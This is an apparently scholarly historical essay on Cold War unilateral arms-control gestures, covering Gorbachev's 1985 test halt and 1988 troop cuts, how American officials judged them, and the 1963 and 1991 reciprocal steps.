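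### Could Washington check the halt, or count on it?

The aides who drafted Reagan's reply named verification as one of the two main obstacles to progress on testing, along with the size of the nuclear arsenals. Any serious limit, they wrote, would require more confidence in monitoring than either country then had. They meant monitoring both a complete halt, which requires telling a small explosion from an earthquake or a mining blast, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which also requires estimating an explosion's size because it limits tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). The two governments had signed that treaty in 1974, but the United States had not ratified it.

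In a letter of December 1985, Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to settle suspicions of cheating if the United States joined the halt. The Soviets had refused such access for 25 years, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening. But Reagan still refused to stop testing, concluding on 23 December that as long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". Verification was a real difficulty, but solving it would not have produced a joint halt.

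Critics were right that Moscow could start testing again at any time, and Gorbachev never pretended otherwise. The Soviet return to testing did the most damage in 1961 because the United States had also stopped and needed months to recover. In 1985 the United States was still testing, so it would have lost nothing if Gorbachev had resumed without warning. The risk of another 1961 was a reason for Reagan to keep the Nevada test site ready if he joined the halt, but a weaker reason to doubt that Gorbachev wanted him to join.

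### A letter one day, a broadcast the next

Reagan's aides also objected to how Gorbachev had made the offer. In the draft reply, they complained that he had gone public "at a juncture and in a fashion" better suited to propaganda than to negotiation. Matlock later explained that when the Soviets expected no agreement, they usually published a proposal as they delivered it. In August, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a memorandum that included the phrase "grandstand call".

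This complaint overlooked the private letter of 10 June, in which Gorbachev had proposed a joint halt. But the Americans were right that he wanted publicity. The officials who wrote the secret note of December 1986 planned the resumption of testing to preserve the halt's "positive foreign policy result". They recommended a broadcast on a Thursday, because Western media carried their fullest analysis at the end of the week. An accompanying draft order, the Wilson Center's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), instructed the Party's propaganda department to support the statement in the media at home and abroad.

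Western officials also considered the propaganda value of their own proposals on testing. In October 1954, according to a chronology of American test-ban policy in the online archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group, a British diplomat suggested offering the Soviets a halt "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". The Americans decided against it. In August 1985 McFarlane advised Reagan that private talks on testing might break the stalemate, and that if Gorbachev refused them, "our public posture will subsequently be strengthened". Officials who thought this way about their own offers naturally looked for the same calculation in Gorbachev's.

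Publicity also made the halt harder to abandon. Gorbachev continued it without US reciprocation, as Osgood's rules required, and this caused him political trouble at home. When he extended the halt in August 1986, he acknowledged a "tone of alarm" in letters from Soviet citizens who feared for the country's security, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he was mainly addressing critics of Reagan in Western Europe and the United States. It also noted that he had made unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public and might be under pressure to resume testing. He would not have needed to defend the halt so much at home if it had been an empty gesture.

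In April 1986 Gorbachev asked a group of visiting American congressmen why, if his proposals were propaganda, the United States did not accept them and test his intentions. The National Security Archive has published his remarks.

### What a joint halt would have cost the United States

Taking Gorbachev's offer of a joint halt seriously would have meant giving up tests that the Reagan administration wanted. Reagan had begun modernising American nuclear forces in 1981, reviving the B-1 bomber and planning to deploy the MX missile and put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union had started its own modernisation in the late 1970s, and that work had slowed by 1985. A joint halt would therefore have come in the middle of the American programme but near the end of the Soviet one. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, writes that officials in Washington saw the offer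 as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans".

The other worry was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense project, which he refused to trade away. Part of the research was on a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and engineers could not develop it without nuclear tests. Some American officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to stop this work, and that was probably one of his aims. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit that explained how limits on testing would constrain American work on directed-energy and space weapons.

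Washington correctly suspected that the Soviet halt was meant to hinder American missile defence, but this did not show that Gorbachev was hostile. A Soviet leader planning an attack would have wanted to hinder it, and so would one who only feared that the United States could strike first and use its defences to block Soviet retaliation.

The American refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much Washington trusted Gorbachev. In Kydd's model, a peaceful player refuses to cooperate only because it doubts the other side. Reagan's administration preferred to keep testing even if the Soviets had sincerely stopped, because it thought it needed tests to keep its deterrent working. Better evidence of Soviet intentions could not have removed that reason. This preference also made Washington look, from Moscow, much like the model's hostile player, whatever its actual motives.

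### The offer to watch an explosion

Reagan answered by inviting Soviet experts to the Nevada test site to observe and measure an American nuclear test, an idea that grew out of his 1984 proposal at the United Nations. His letter is dated 27 July, and in the August draft his aides described it as having crossed with Gorbachev's. Bidgood and Revill, however, quote an American memorandum urging colleagues to send the proposal at once "so we can announce it as a counter to the Soviet ploy". The White House spokesman told reporters about the invitation shortly before Gorbachev's public announcement. In August Reagan extended the invitation to future underground tests, according to *Reagan not ready yet*, a New Zealand newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

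TASS, the Soviet news agency, called the invitation a distraction from Washington's reluctance to limit testing. Gorbachev defended his refusal in a letter of 12 September, writing that to continue testing "in the presence of somebody's observers" would be "nothing else but the same arms race". His objection was reasonable, because Soviet experts in Nevada would have improved the measurement of explosions, and better measurement matters only to governments that intend to keep testing. But he also passed up an easy chance to reduce American worries about verification. Each leader had made an offer that the other could accept only by giving up his own policy on testing, and each then cited the refusal as evidence of bad faith.

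### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists found a way around this. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a nuclear physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was already arguing for seismic stations around both countries' test sites. He and his co-authors later called the offer an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy.

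On 28 May 1986 the council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around each country's main test site. The stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to the council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The Party's leaders formally endorsed the work on 9 July in the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), and American scientists installed their first instruments that week. Teams of two Americans were to take turns staying at the Soviet site, and Soviet scientists were to work at the stations around Nevada.

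Jon Berger, a seismologist at the University of California, San Diego, who took part, told the Los Angeles Times in *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific reasons for the invitation, but he thought the experiments could still be valuable. He was surely right on both counts, because the stations served Gorbachev's campaign for a test ban and also let foreigners take their own readings at a place the Soviet government had long kept closed.

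The monitoring near Semipalatinsk was clearly better demonstrative verification than the single tour of half-converted American laboratories in 1972, because the scientists arrived while the Soviet halt was still in force, brought their own instruments and stayed. But their three stations could not monitor the Arctic test site or the rest of Soviet territory as closely. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in Kazakhstan to test the network's sensitivity. By then the Soviets had resumed nuclear testing, so the halt that the scientists had shown how to monitor was over.

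### What followed the halt

American and Soviet experts held six rounds of talks on testing in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in September. The 1974 treaty and a companion agreement on peaceful explosions entered into force in December 1990.

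Bidgood and Revill give the halt some credit for reviving the subject, but the result was closer to what Reagan had asked for in 1985 than to what Gorbachev had wanted. Soviet experts went to Nevada to watch a nuclear test, which Gorbachev had dismissed as a continuation of the arms race, and the treaties limited the size of explosions without ending them.

The halt may have done more to change attitudes. The political scientist Alan Collins argues that the Soviets' willingness to persist despite American resistance began to break down Western distrust. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in a 1990 study of reciprocity between the great powers, conclude that the halt gave the Soviet Union a more peaceful image among the American public, US allies and "a few Reagan administration officials". Time reported in August 1985, in *Disarming Tiff*, that the Soviets were already winning the publicity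 contest. These claims are plausible, but the effect of the halt is hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's other actions in the same years, which included withdrawing from old positions in the arms talks and reforming his country at home.

On 5 October 1991, Gorbachev declared another halt, this time for one year, as part of his response to the nuclear cuts President George H. W. Bush had announced the week before. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and Russia kept to the halt. Bush did not want to stop testing, but supporters of a ban in Congress could now argue that the United States' rival had stopped and was no longer an enemy. In the autumn of 1992 they attached a nine-month halt to a spending bill, along with strict limits on later tests, and Bush signed it. It is hard to say how much they owed to Gorbachev's example and how much to the end of the Cold War. The law prohibited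 American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested first, nearly the same condition Gorbachev had set for himself ten years earlier.

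## Whom did Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 persuade, and why?

On 7 December 1988, three years after he stopped nuclear testing, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, a step that was harder to undo than the testing halt. The New York Times compared the speech to Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, and many people in the West concluded that the Soviet threat was fading. Officials in Washington reacted less strongly. Ronald Reagan and George Shultz had decided months earlier, on other evidence, that Soviet aims had changed. President-elect George H. W. Bush's incoming advisers thought the speech was mostly rhetoric. They changed their minds during 1989, when Soviet tanks began to leave Eastern Europe and Gorbachev let communist governments there fall.

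### What Gorbachev promised

*Mikhail Gorbachev's Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988* gives overlapping figures for different areas. Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops from Soviet forces as a whole, about a tenth of the total. He would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991, and disband six tank divisions stationed there. From those countries and the European part of the Soviet Union together, he would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft. A summary by the National Security Archive places all 10,000 tanks in Eastern Europe, twice the number he promised to withdraw from there.

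He also promised to bring home units trained for assault landings and for crossing rivers under fire. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks, making their structure "unambiguously defensive". These cuts did not depend on the talks on conventional forces then under way in Vienna.

### Why the choice of units mattered

NATO feared a sudden armoured attack across the border between the two Germanies. A surprise attack needs tanks close to the front, engineers to bridge rivers, and airborne troops to seize crossings before the defenders blow them up. If those units are a thousand kilometres back, the attacker must bring them forward by rail, and the defender's satellites will probably detect the trains. A defender can hold ground with infantry, mines, artillery and anti-tank missiles, and needs far less of the equipment that Gorbachev offered to remove.

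Pulling back six tank divisions would therefore have taken some reserve strength from a Soviet government that only wanted to defend itself, but much of the chance of surprise from one planning to invade West Germany. A costly signal in Kydd's sense depends on this difference in losses. The Los Angeles Times article *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts* calculated in January 1989 that the withdrawal would remove more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions in the region but only about 10% of the troops. It described the removal of the assault units as perhaps the most important part, because NATO found them particularly threatening.

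A hostile government could still have made these cuts. By American estimates the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had a strong advantage over NATO in almost every category of forces, and about 450,000 Soviet troops would remain in the region. A patient aggressor might have accepted a few weaker years in exchange for Western credit and a smaller NATO. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* added that a shortage of young men was already making it hard for Moscow to keep an army of 5.1 million, and that nobody knew whether the cuts would remove combat troops or construction brigades. Both were reasonable doubts about the cut of 500,000 men, but they hardly applied to the withdrawal of the tank divisions.

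On 7 December, no troops had yet been withdrawn. Reagan said that day that history would regard the cut as significant "if it is carried out speedily and in full" (NZPA-Reuter, *Soviets to cut Armed Forces by 500,000 men*). Breaking the promise would have embarrassed Gorbachev, but the Soviet army would lose tanks only as he carried it out.

### What Reagan and Shultz had already seen

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Reagan signed in December 1987, had prepared some observers for Gorbachev's 1988 speech. It eliminated a whole class of missiles. Washington gave up missiles too, and American intelligence analysts believed that the treaty left the Soviet ability to fight a nuclear war intact. But it showed that Moscow would destroy far more missiles than the Americans did and make large concessions on foreign inspection.

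The withdrawal from Afghanistan, which Gorbachev announced in February 1988 and began that spring, was evidence on a different question: whether the Soviet Union would use force elsewhere to keep communist governments in power. It had claimed the right to do so under the Brezhnev Doctrine. Shultz later explained that officials thought a withdrawal would break the principle of "never letting go". The evidence was ambiguous, because a hostile government might also abandon a losing war, but the Soviets lost a client state and a good deal of prestige by withdrawing.

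Reagan and Shultz changed their minds about Soviet aims before Gorbachev decided on the troop cuts, so the cuts cannot be what persuaded them. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo traces the change in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for this case and two others. Until mid-1987 Reagan still thought Soviet aims were expansionist. He and Shultz began to reconsider when Gorbachev accepted the American terms on missiles. By the spring of 1988, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections, term limits and independent courts had convinced them that Soviet aims had changed. In Moscow that spring, Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

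Personal contact also mattered to Reagan. He met Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988, came to like him, and cited this as a reason to trust him. He also privately gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was struck when some of them received exit permits. Moscow gave up almost nothing by granting the permits, but neither leader discussed them in public, so Reagan could not easily dismiss them as propaganda, as his aides had dismissed the test halt.

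Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had said in 1984 that she could do business with Gorbachev. Three weeks before the speech, she told American interviewers that East and West were no longer in a cold war. As with Reagan, the cuts at most confirmed a view she already held.

Weinberger shared Reagan's suspicion of Moscow at the start and never lost it. In 1990 he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviets had given up their "long-term aggressive designs". He judged Gorbachev by Gorbachev's commitment to communism, so no withdrawal of troops would have persuaded him.

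### The analysts who did not expect it

Two weeks before the speech, American intelligence agencies completed a top-secret estimate of what the Soviets would do about conventional forces in Europe. The agencies expected Moscow to seek mutual reductions, because these would preserve the balance of forces, and thought an agreement might take years. They thought the Soviets might withdraw some troops from Hungary for political effect. They also warned that Moscow might reorganise its forces, mainly to make units better at fighting a long war against NATO, and present this as a unilateral cut.

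That warning gave the analysts an explanation for almost any cut. But by their own reasoning, Gorbachev's cut should have persuaded them. If a hostile Soviet government would insist on trading reductions, it would very rarely give up half a million men for nothing in return.

Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, was testifying to the Senate Intelligence Committee in closed session as Gorbachev spoke. He had just dismissed the story of very large cuts as "plausible but totally unfounded" when a news bulletin reported a cut of 500,000 troops. He told the senators that his colleagues had struggled to get even a cut of 50,000 to 60,000 considered. If they had predicted the real number a week earlier, he said, "we would have been told we were crazy". He also admitted that he would not have published such a forecast. Analysts therefore failed to predict the cut partly because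 of what they thought their superiors would accept.

Analysts still disagreed when they prepared a new estimate in April 1989. Some thought Soviet policy was "largely tactical, driven by the need for breathing space from the competition", and expected Moscow to become combative again once its economy recovered. Others saw "lasting shifts in Soviet behavior". The National Security Archive says Soviet documents have since shown that the second group was "precisely correct". The documents support that judgment for Gorbachev's policy in Europe, but the same leadership was still hiding a biological weapons programme.

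### The new administration

Gorbachev went straight from the United Nations to lunch with Reagan and Bush on Governors Island in New York harbour. According to the American transcript, Reagan said he had received a brief report on the speech and "it all sounded good to him". Bush said that he had seen the speech on television and that the hall had looked full. Gorbachev said several times that his proposals were meant to make the new president's life easier. Bush replied that he would need "a little time to review the issues".

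Some of this awkwardness came from the surprise. Even the Soviet ambassador in Washington seems not to have known what the speech would contain, and it drew applause before Bush's advisers could study the offer. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss a unilateral step privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as a stunt.

Western officials also had reasons to resist persuasion whether or not Gorbachev was sincere. On the day of the speech, the Italian defence minister, Valerio Zanone, complained to the American envoy Paul Nitze in Rome that it was hard to maintain defence spending because parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat". Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had the same worry. He wrote in his memoir that Gorbachev had created "a heady atmosphere of optimism" with a "largely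 rhetorical flourish", and that an early summit would let Gorbachev declare the Cold War over without doing anything of substance. Two days after Bush's inauguration, Scowcroft said on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev seemed interested in making trouble within the Western alliance.

Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, came from the CIA, where he had been among the strongest sceptics about Gorbachev. In February 1989 Bush ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union that took months and recommended little change. In *Reply*, Alan Collins (1999) describes the administration's position in early 1989 as "status quo plus". In April Dick Cheney, the new defence secretary, predicted on television that Gorbachev would ultimately fail and that someone far more hostile to the West would replace him. The White House distanced itself from the remark.

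The National Security Archive argues that this caution delayed arms reductions by at least a year, since Gorbachev was ready for a treaty to halve long-range nuclear weapons, which the two governments signed only in 1991. Soviet papers show that he was eager, but disputes over cruise missiles at sea had already held up the treaty under Reagan, and a friendlier reading of the speech would not have settled them.

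### How far the cuts went, and when the doubters moved

Soviet tanks began leaving Hungary in April 1989, in front of Western reporters. By October, the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates American intelligence estimates, was reporting on the status of the withdrawals. According to Yarhi-Milo, American perceptions of the military balance changed only in late 1989, after the Soviets had begun to carry out the reductions, and not in response to the announcement alone.

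The last Soviet troops left Hungary and Czechoslovakia in June 1991. This went well beyond Gorbachev's promise, but the new governments in both countries had demanded a full withdrawal. Before signing a treaty on conventional forces in November 1990, the Soviets moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and vehicles east of the Urals, far from Germany and outside the treaty's limits, instead of destroying them. Outsiders found it harder to judge whether Gorbachev had cut the promised 500,000 troops, because he did not want to publish full figures.

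Bush's advisers had other evidence besides the withdrawals. The Communists did very badly in Poland's partly free elections in June 1989, and in August the country got a non-communist prime minister. The Soviet troops stationed there did nothing to stop it. Bush had proposed a joint ceiling on American and Soviet troops in Europe at the end of May, and in July, after visiting Poland and Hungary, he wrote to Gorbachev suggesting a meeting. They met at Malta in December, a year after Governors Island and three weeks after the Berlin Wall opened.

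| Reader | When the view of Soviet aims changed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and Shultz | 1987 to mid-1988 | Missile treaty, Afghanistan, political reform, personal dealings |
| Weinberger | Never | Gorbachev's continued commitment to communism |
| Intelligence agencies | From mid-1989, incompletely | Mainly Soviet military capabilities |
| Bush and his advisers | Gradually, May to December 1989 | Withdrawals under way, Soviet inaction in Eastern Europe |

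The intelligence agencies had only partly changed their view. Five days after the Berlin Wall opened, an estimate still treated the Warsaw Pact's intentions as hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

### Four explanations against the dates

Kydd (2000) applies his model to Gorbachev's reassurance of the West, and much of the chronology fits. Reagan and Shultz changed their views after the Soviets had accepted real losses, and Bush's advisers changed theirs as Soviet tanks withdrew and the Soviet Union lost allies. The Soviet steps also grew larger over time, as the model requires. Weinberger, who remained unpersuaded, fits only if he believed that a hostile Soviet leader would have done all the same things. That belief is consistent with the model, but the model cannot explain why he held it when Shultz, who saw the same events, did not.

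To explain such differences, Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders notice vivid information, especially impressions from meetings, and evidence that matches their own theories of how states behave. She argues that intelligence agencies rely on what they measure best, usually the rival's weapons. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev and the agencies' long doubts both fit this argument. She also found that leaders paid little attention to whether a rival's forces were offensive or defensive, so Gorbachev's decision to cut tank divisions in particular may have made little difference to them.

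The timing is a problem for her account of the agencies. They revised their view of Soviet aims in mid-1989, some months before Americans changed their view of the military balance. Analysts who inferred aims from weapons should have changed their view of the balance first. She also doesn't claim that personal impressions are a reliable guide. One of her other cases is Neville Chamberlain, who met Hitler in September 1938 and judged that he "could be relied upon when he had given his word".

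Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, compares the Soviet troop cuts of 1956, 1960 and 1988 and argues that rivals believe a signal when the leader who sends it puts his own position at risk. Gorbachev certainly took that risk. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev found him "clearly nervous" at the Politburo meeting of 3 November 1988, which the defence minister attended. Chernyaev warned him that officers would need housing and compensation. Gorbachev never fully followed the advice, and the army's growing resentment contributed to the attempted coup of August 1991. Outsiders could see little of this at the time. The risk they could see suggested that Gorbachev was sincere, but also that he might lose office. Cheney feared that he might, and Gorbachev's sincerity could not reassure him.

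Scholars have argued over how much this fear mattered. Collins's *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) made the case for Osgood's strategy. Jason Ralph, replying in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), accepted that it had played a role but attributed Washington's slowness less to doubt about Gorbachev's aims than to doubt about whether he could carry them out. Collins answered that someone would have to show how influential such doubters were. He thought the administration had suffered from "clever bear syndrome", the suspicion that each concession was a trick. He also argued that Reagan's officials accepted Soviet concessions without reciprocating because they credited their own toughness for them. Officials who see concessions this way can learn little from them about a rival's intentions, however many the rival makes.

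Gorbachev followed Osgood's strategy only in part. He announced his steps, carried them out and kept going without an answer, as Osgood advised. But Osgood wanted the sender to hold back the larger risks until the opponent reciprocated, and Gorbachev took a larger risk because he had received no reply. In the summer of 1988 his advisers still mostly imagined a reduction of 500,000 troops as part of a mutual deal. When the Americans, busy with an election, did not respond to other Soviet proposals, he decided in late October to make the cut alone. Collins allows that Gorbachev's use of the strategy was "perhaps unconscious".

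Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) explain the Soviet retreat mainly by economic decline. If they are right, a hostile government might have had to make the same cuts, so the cuts were poor evidence of goodwill. Gorbachev's words support this explanation. On 3 November he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States on "military needs", and that if the figures came out, his new foreign policy would "go to hell". MacEachin had predicted before the speech that economic pressure would force Gorbachev to reduce the military's share of resources.

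The timing suggests that economic trouble does not fully explain the cuts. By American estimates, the Soviet economy had been in serious trouble since the mid-1970s, yet earlier leaders kept building up their forces. In the summer of 1988 the Soviets had offered to cut the same 500,000 troops as part of a trade, so a need for savings explains why Gorbachev wanted a smaller army better than it explains why he made the cuts without getting anything in return. He may have been unwilling to wait years for a treaty, but the Soviet documents link his haste more to the new American president than to the budget.

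If economic decline would have driven nearly all hostile governments to make the same cuts, the cuts showed almost nothing. If it would have driven half of them to, an observer who was initially 40% confident that Moscow was peaceful, and expected 90% of peaceful governments to make such cuts, should have become about 55% confident, just enough for a peaceful player in Kydd's game to cooperate. A hostile government short of money would probably begin with construction brigades and old equipment far from the front, and cut the tank divisions in Germany last. Economic decline therefore greatly weakens the 500,000-troop cut as evidence of peaceful intentions, but weakens the withdrawal of the six tank divisions much less.

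## When has a unilateral step been answered, and did the answer last?

Washington took most of 1989 to respond to Gorbachev's troop cuts, but Moscow has twice answered an American step within days. John F. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 led to a treaty within eight weeks. George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts of September 1991 led to much larger reductions that no treaty has covered, and the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised.

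### Kennedy's halt, 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy said in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet government stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Within days Khrushchev said the Soviet Union was ending production of strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up an emergency line between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

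In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the exchange as a rough trial of Osgood's strategy. He found that each side had answered the other's gestures and that tension fell, although neither gave up much. American scientists had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and still had the results to study, and the Soviet air force probably meant to phase out the bombers anyway. In Kydd's model, gestures that give up so little should persuade nobody. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments only eight months earlier, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, so both leaders may already have wanted calmer relations. The exchange had slowed by the autumn, and Kennedy's assassination in November ended it, but the treaty remains in force.

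### What Bush and Gorbachev promised in 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would cut its nuclear forces whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Most of the cuts were in tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons intended for use in battle, which no treaty limited. Gorbachev answered eight days later. The main promises, from the lists in Bidgood and Revill, are below. START is the treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries had signed that July.

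| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range, on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Short-range, at sea | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Remove from the same kinds of vessel and aircraft; store them and eliminate some |
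| Long-range bombers | Take off alert | Take off alert and store their weapons |
| Long-range missiles on land | Take off alert those that START would retire | Take 503 off alert, including 134 with multiple warheads |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for aircraft | Cancel a small mobile long-range missile and a modified short-range missile for bombers |

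Gorbachev added some steps of his own, promising to retire three more missile submarines, with 48 launchers, to cut long-range forces below the START ceilings, and to stop nuclear testing for a year. He did not grant all of Bush's requests, such as confining work on new land-based missiles to one type with a single warhead. Bush did not accept Gorbachev's proposal that both countries move the nuclear weapons of their tactical aircraft into central storage, and American bombs stayed in Europe. Bush announced more cuts on 28 January 1992. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, followed the next day with a statement that, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, reaffirmed and somewhat expanded Gorbachev's pledges.

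The United States quickly kept its promise to take its bombers off alert. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews at Grand Forks, North Dakota, starting their planes the next morning and taxiing out of the alert area. Crews at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases did the same, and by evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. The air force could have quickly put the planes back on alert, so the step gave up little, but Soviet satellites could check it far more easily than they could count dismantled shells.

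### Why Moscow answered

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed after three days, but Mikhail Tsypkin, a scholar quoted by Bidgood and Revill, describes it as a "loss of civilian control" over the nuclear arsenal. Thousands of nuclear artillery shells were spread across the European part of the Soviet Union. An American official called them "a potential disaster waiting to happen" in the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. Bush said in his speech that he did not think the coup had raised the danger of a nuclear attack on the United States, but that both countries could do more to handle and dismantle Soviet warheads safely.

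Soviet leaders may have had the same fear. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, call control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus "a paramount concern" for the Soviet side, and cite the actions of the Popular Front of Azerbaijan as a sign of the danger. Nikolai Sokov worked in the Soviet foreign ministry at the time, which gives his account some weight, but Bidgood and Revill find it unclear whether such worries affected the Soviet response. If Sokov is right, Soviet leaders had good reason to bring the shells back to Russia even if they distrusted Bush, because a warhead in Azerbaijan threatened Moscow too.

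Bush's proposals were also easy for Gorbachev to accept because he had made many of them himself. The National Security Archive (2016) describes the American initiatives as taking up proposals he had made years earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported that Gorbachev's new defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, had suggested a ban on tactical nuclear weapons to the American secretary of state, James Baker, earlier in September.

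Both governments needed money. The American deficit had reached $200 billion in 1990. Robert Gates recalled Bush asking whether there was "anything we could do militarily to save money" and to show that he recognised a new world. In Moscow, Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official responsible for the defence industry, calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. His memo is dated 16 October, eleven days after the announcement, so it shows what officials hoped to save but not whether the figure persuaded them. According to the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, they also seriously considered scrapping all the long-range bombers, which would have saved more, but Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

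Bush gave up less than his long list suggests. The American navy already wanted to take nuclear Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Gulf War earlier that year had shown that precise conventional weapons could fill many of the roles once planned for tactical nuclear ones. Dick Cheney and his staff were less willing, because they thought the weapons reassured allies. According to Susan Koch, they knew that Bush had decided and that they could not refuse.

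Bush took care over how Moscow heard the news. On the morning of 27 September, James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev in person and apparently gave him a written summary. Bush telephoned later that day. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes Gorbachev as somewhat cautious but positive, and says he approved Bush's plan to express optimism in public about the Soviet reply. Bush also called Yeltsin and the main NATO leaders. The calls came too late for real consultation, and they gave Gorbachev less warning than the day's notice his own letter of July 1985 had given Reagan. Reagan's aides had still seen a stunt, so advance notice alone cannot explain the better reception in 1991. A conversation between two leaders who had dealt with each other for years probably helped more. Gorbachev likewise telephoned Bush an hour before going on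 Soviet television.

Even so, Chernyaev recorded that many senior political and military officials doubted the offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to give a positive answer. Reagan's refusals had given them some grounds for doubt. The promise to act regardless of the reply may have helped Gorbachev's case, since Moscow would have lost little by waiting a few months to see whether the Americans kept it. Gorbachev didn't wait, and replied within eight days.

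Bidgood and Revill argue that some trust must already exist for a rival to read a unilateral step correctly, and they cite American and Soviet cooperation against Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. They also note that both countries had nearly finished modernising their nuclear forces. Fear, money and the private call are also plausible explanations. In 1985, when Washington refused to join the test halt, all these conditions were missing or much weaker. With so many differences between the two cases, nobody can tell which mattered most. Gorbachev would probably have answered quickly if he trusted Bush, but he might also have done so without trust if he badly needed to secure the warheads and cut spending.

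### What became of the 1991 promises

Koch (2018) reports in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, a larger cut than in any comparable period. By mid-1992 Russia had brought home the tactical warheads from Ukraine and the other former Soviet republics. Bidgood and Revill also credit the exchange with helping to prepare for both START II, a further treaty on long-range weapons, and American assistance in securing Russian nuclear material.

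But the 1991 promises included no inspections, and neither government had to declare how many weapons it had started with. Satellites cannot count warheads in a bunker. Russian officials later said that they had cut their tactical arsenal by three-quarters, but outsiders could not check this without a starting number. In 2018 the American government estimated that Russia still had up to 2,000 such weapons, several times the American total.

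In 2004 American officials complained that Russia had not kept all its promises about its ground forces' weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the promises had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. Russia has since deployed the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, although Gorbachev had promised to eliminate the warheads for such missiles.

The United States has also hedged. Sokov and Potter write that some American officials insisted on keeping a significant portion of the warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and that the government did not decide to retire them until 2010. In 2018 Donald Trump's administration proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and Congress later funded it. Deploying the missile would reverse part of what Bush announced, and Russia would have no treaty to invoke.

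### A pledge about satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and break a satellite into debris. Russia had conducted such a test five months earlier. In December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine for a resolution calling on all states to make the same promise, with Russia and China voting against. More than 30 other governments have made the promise.

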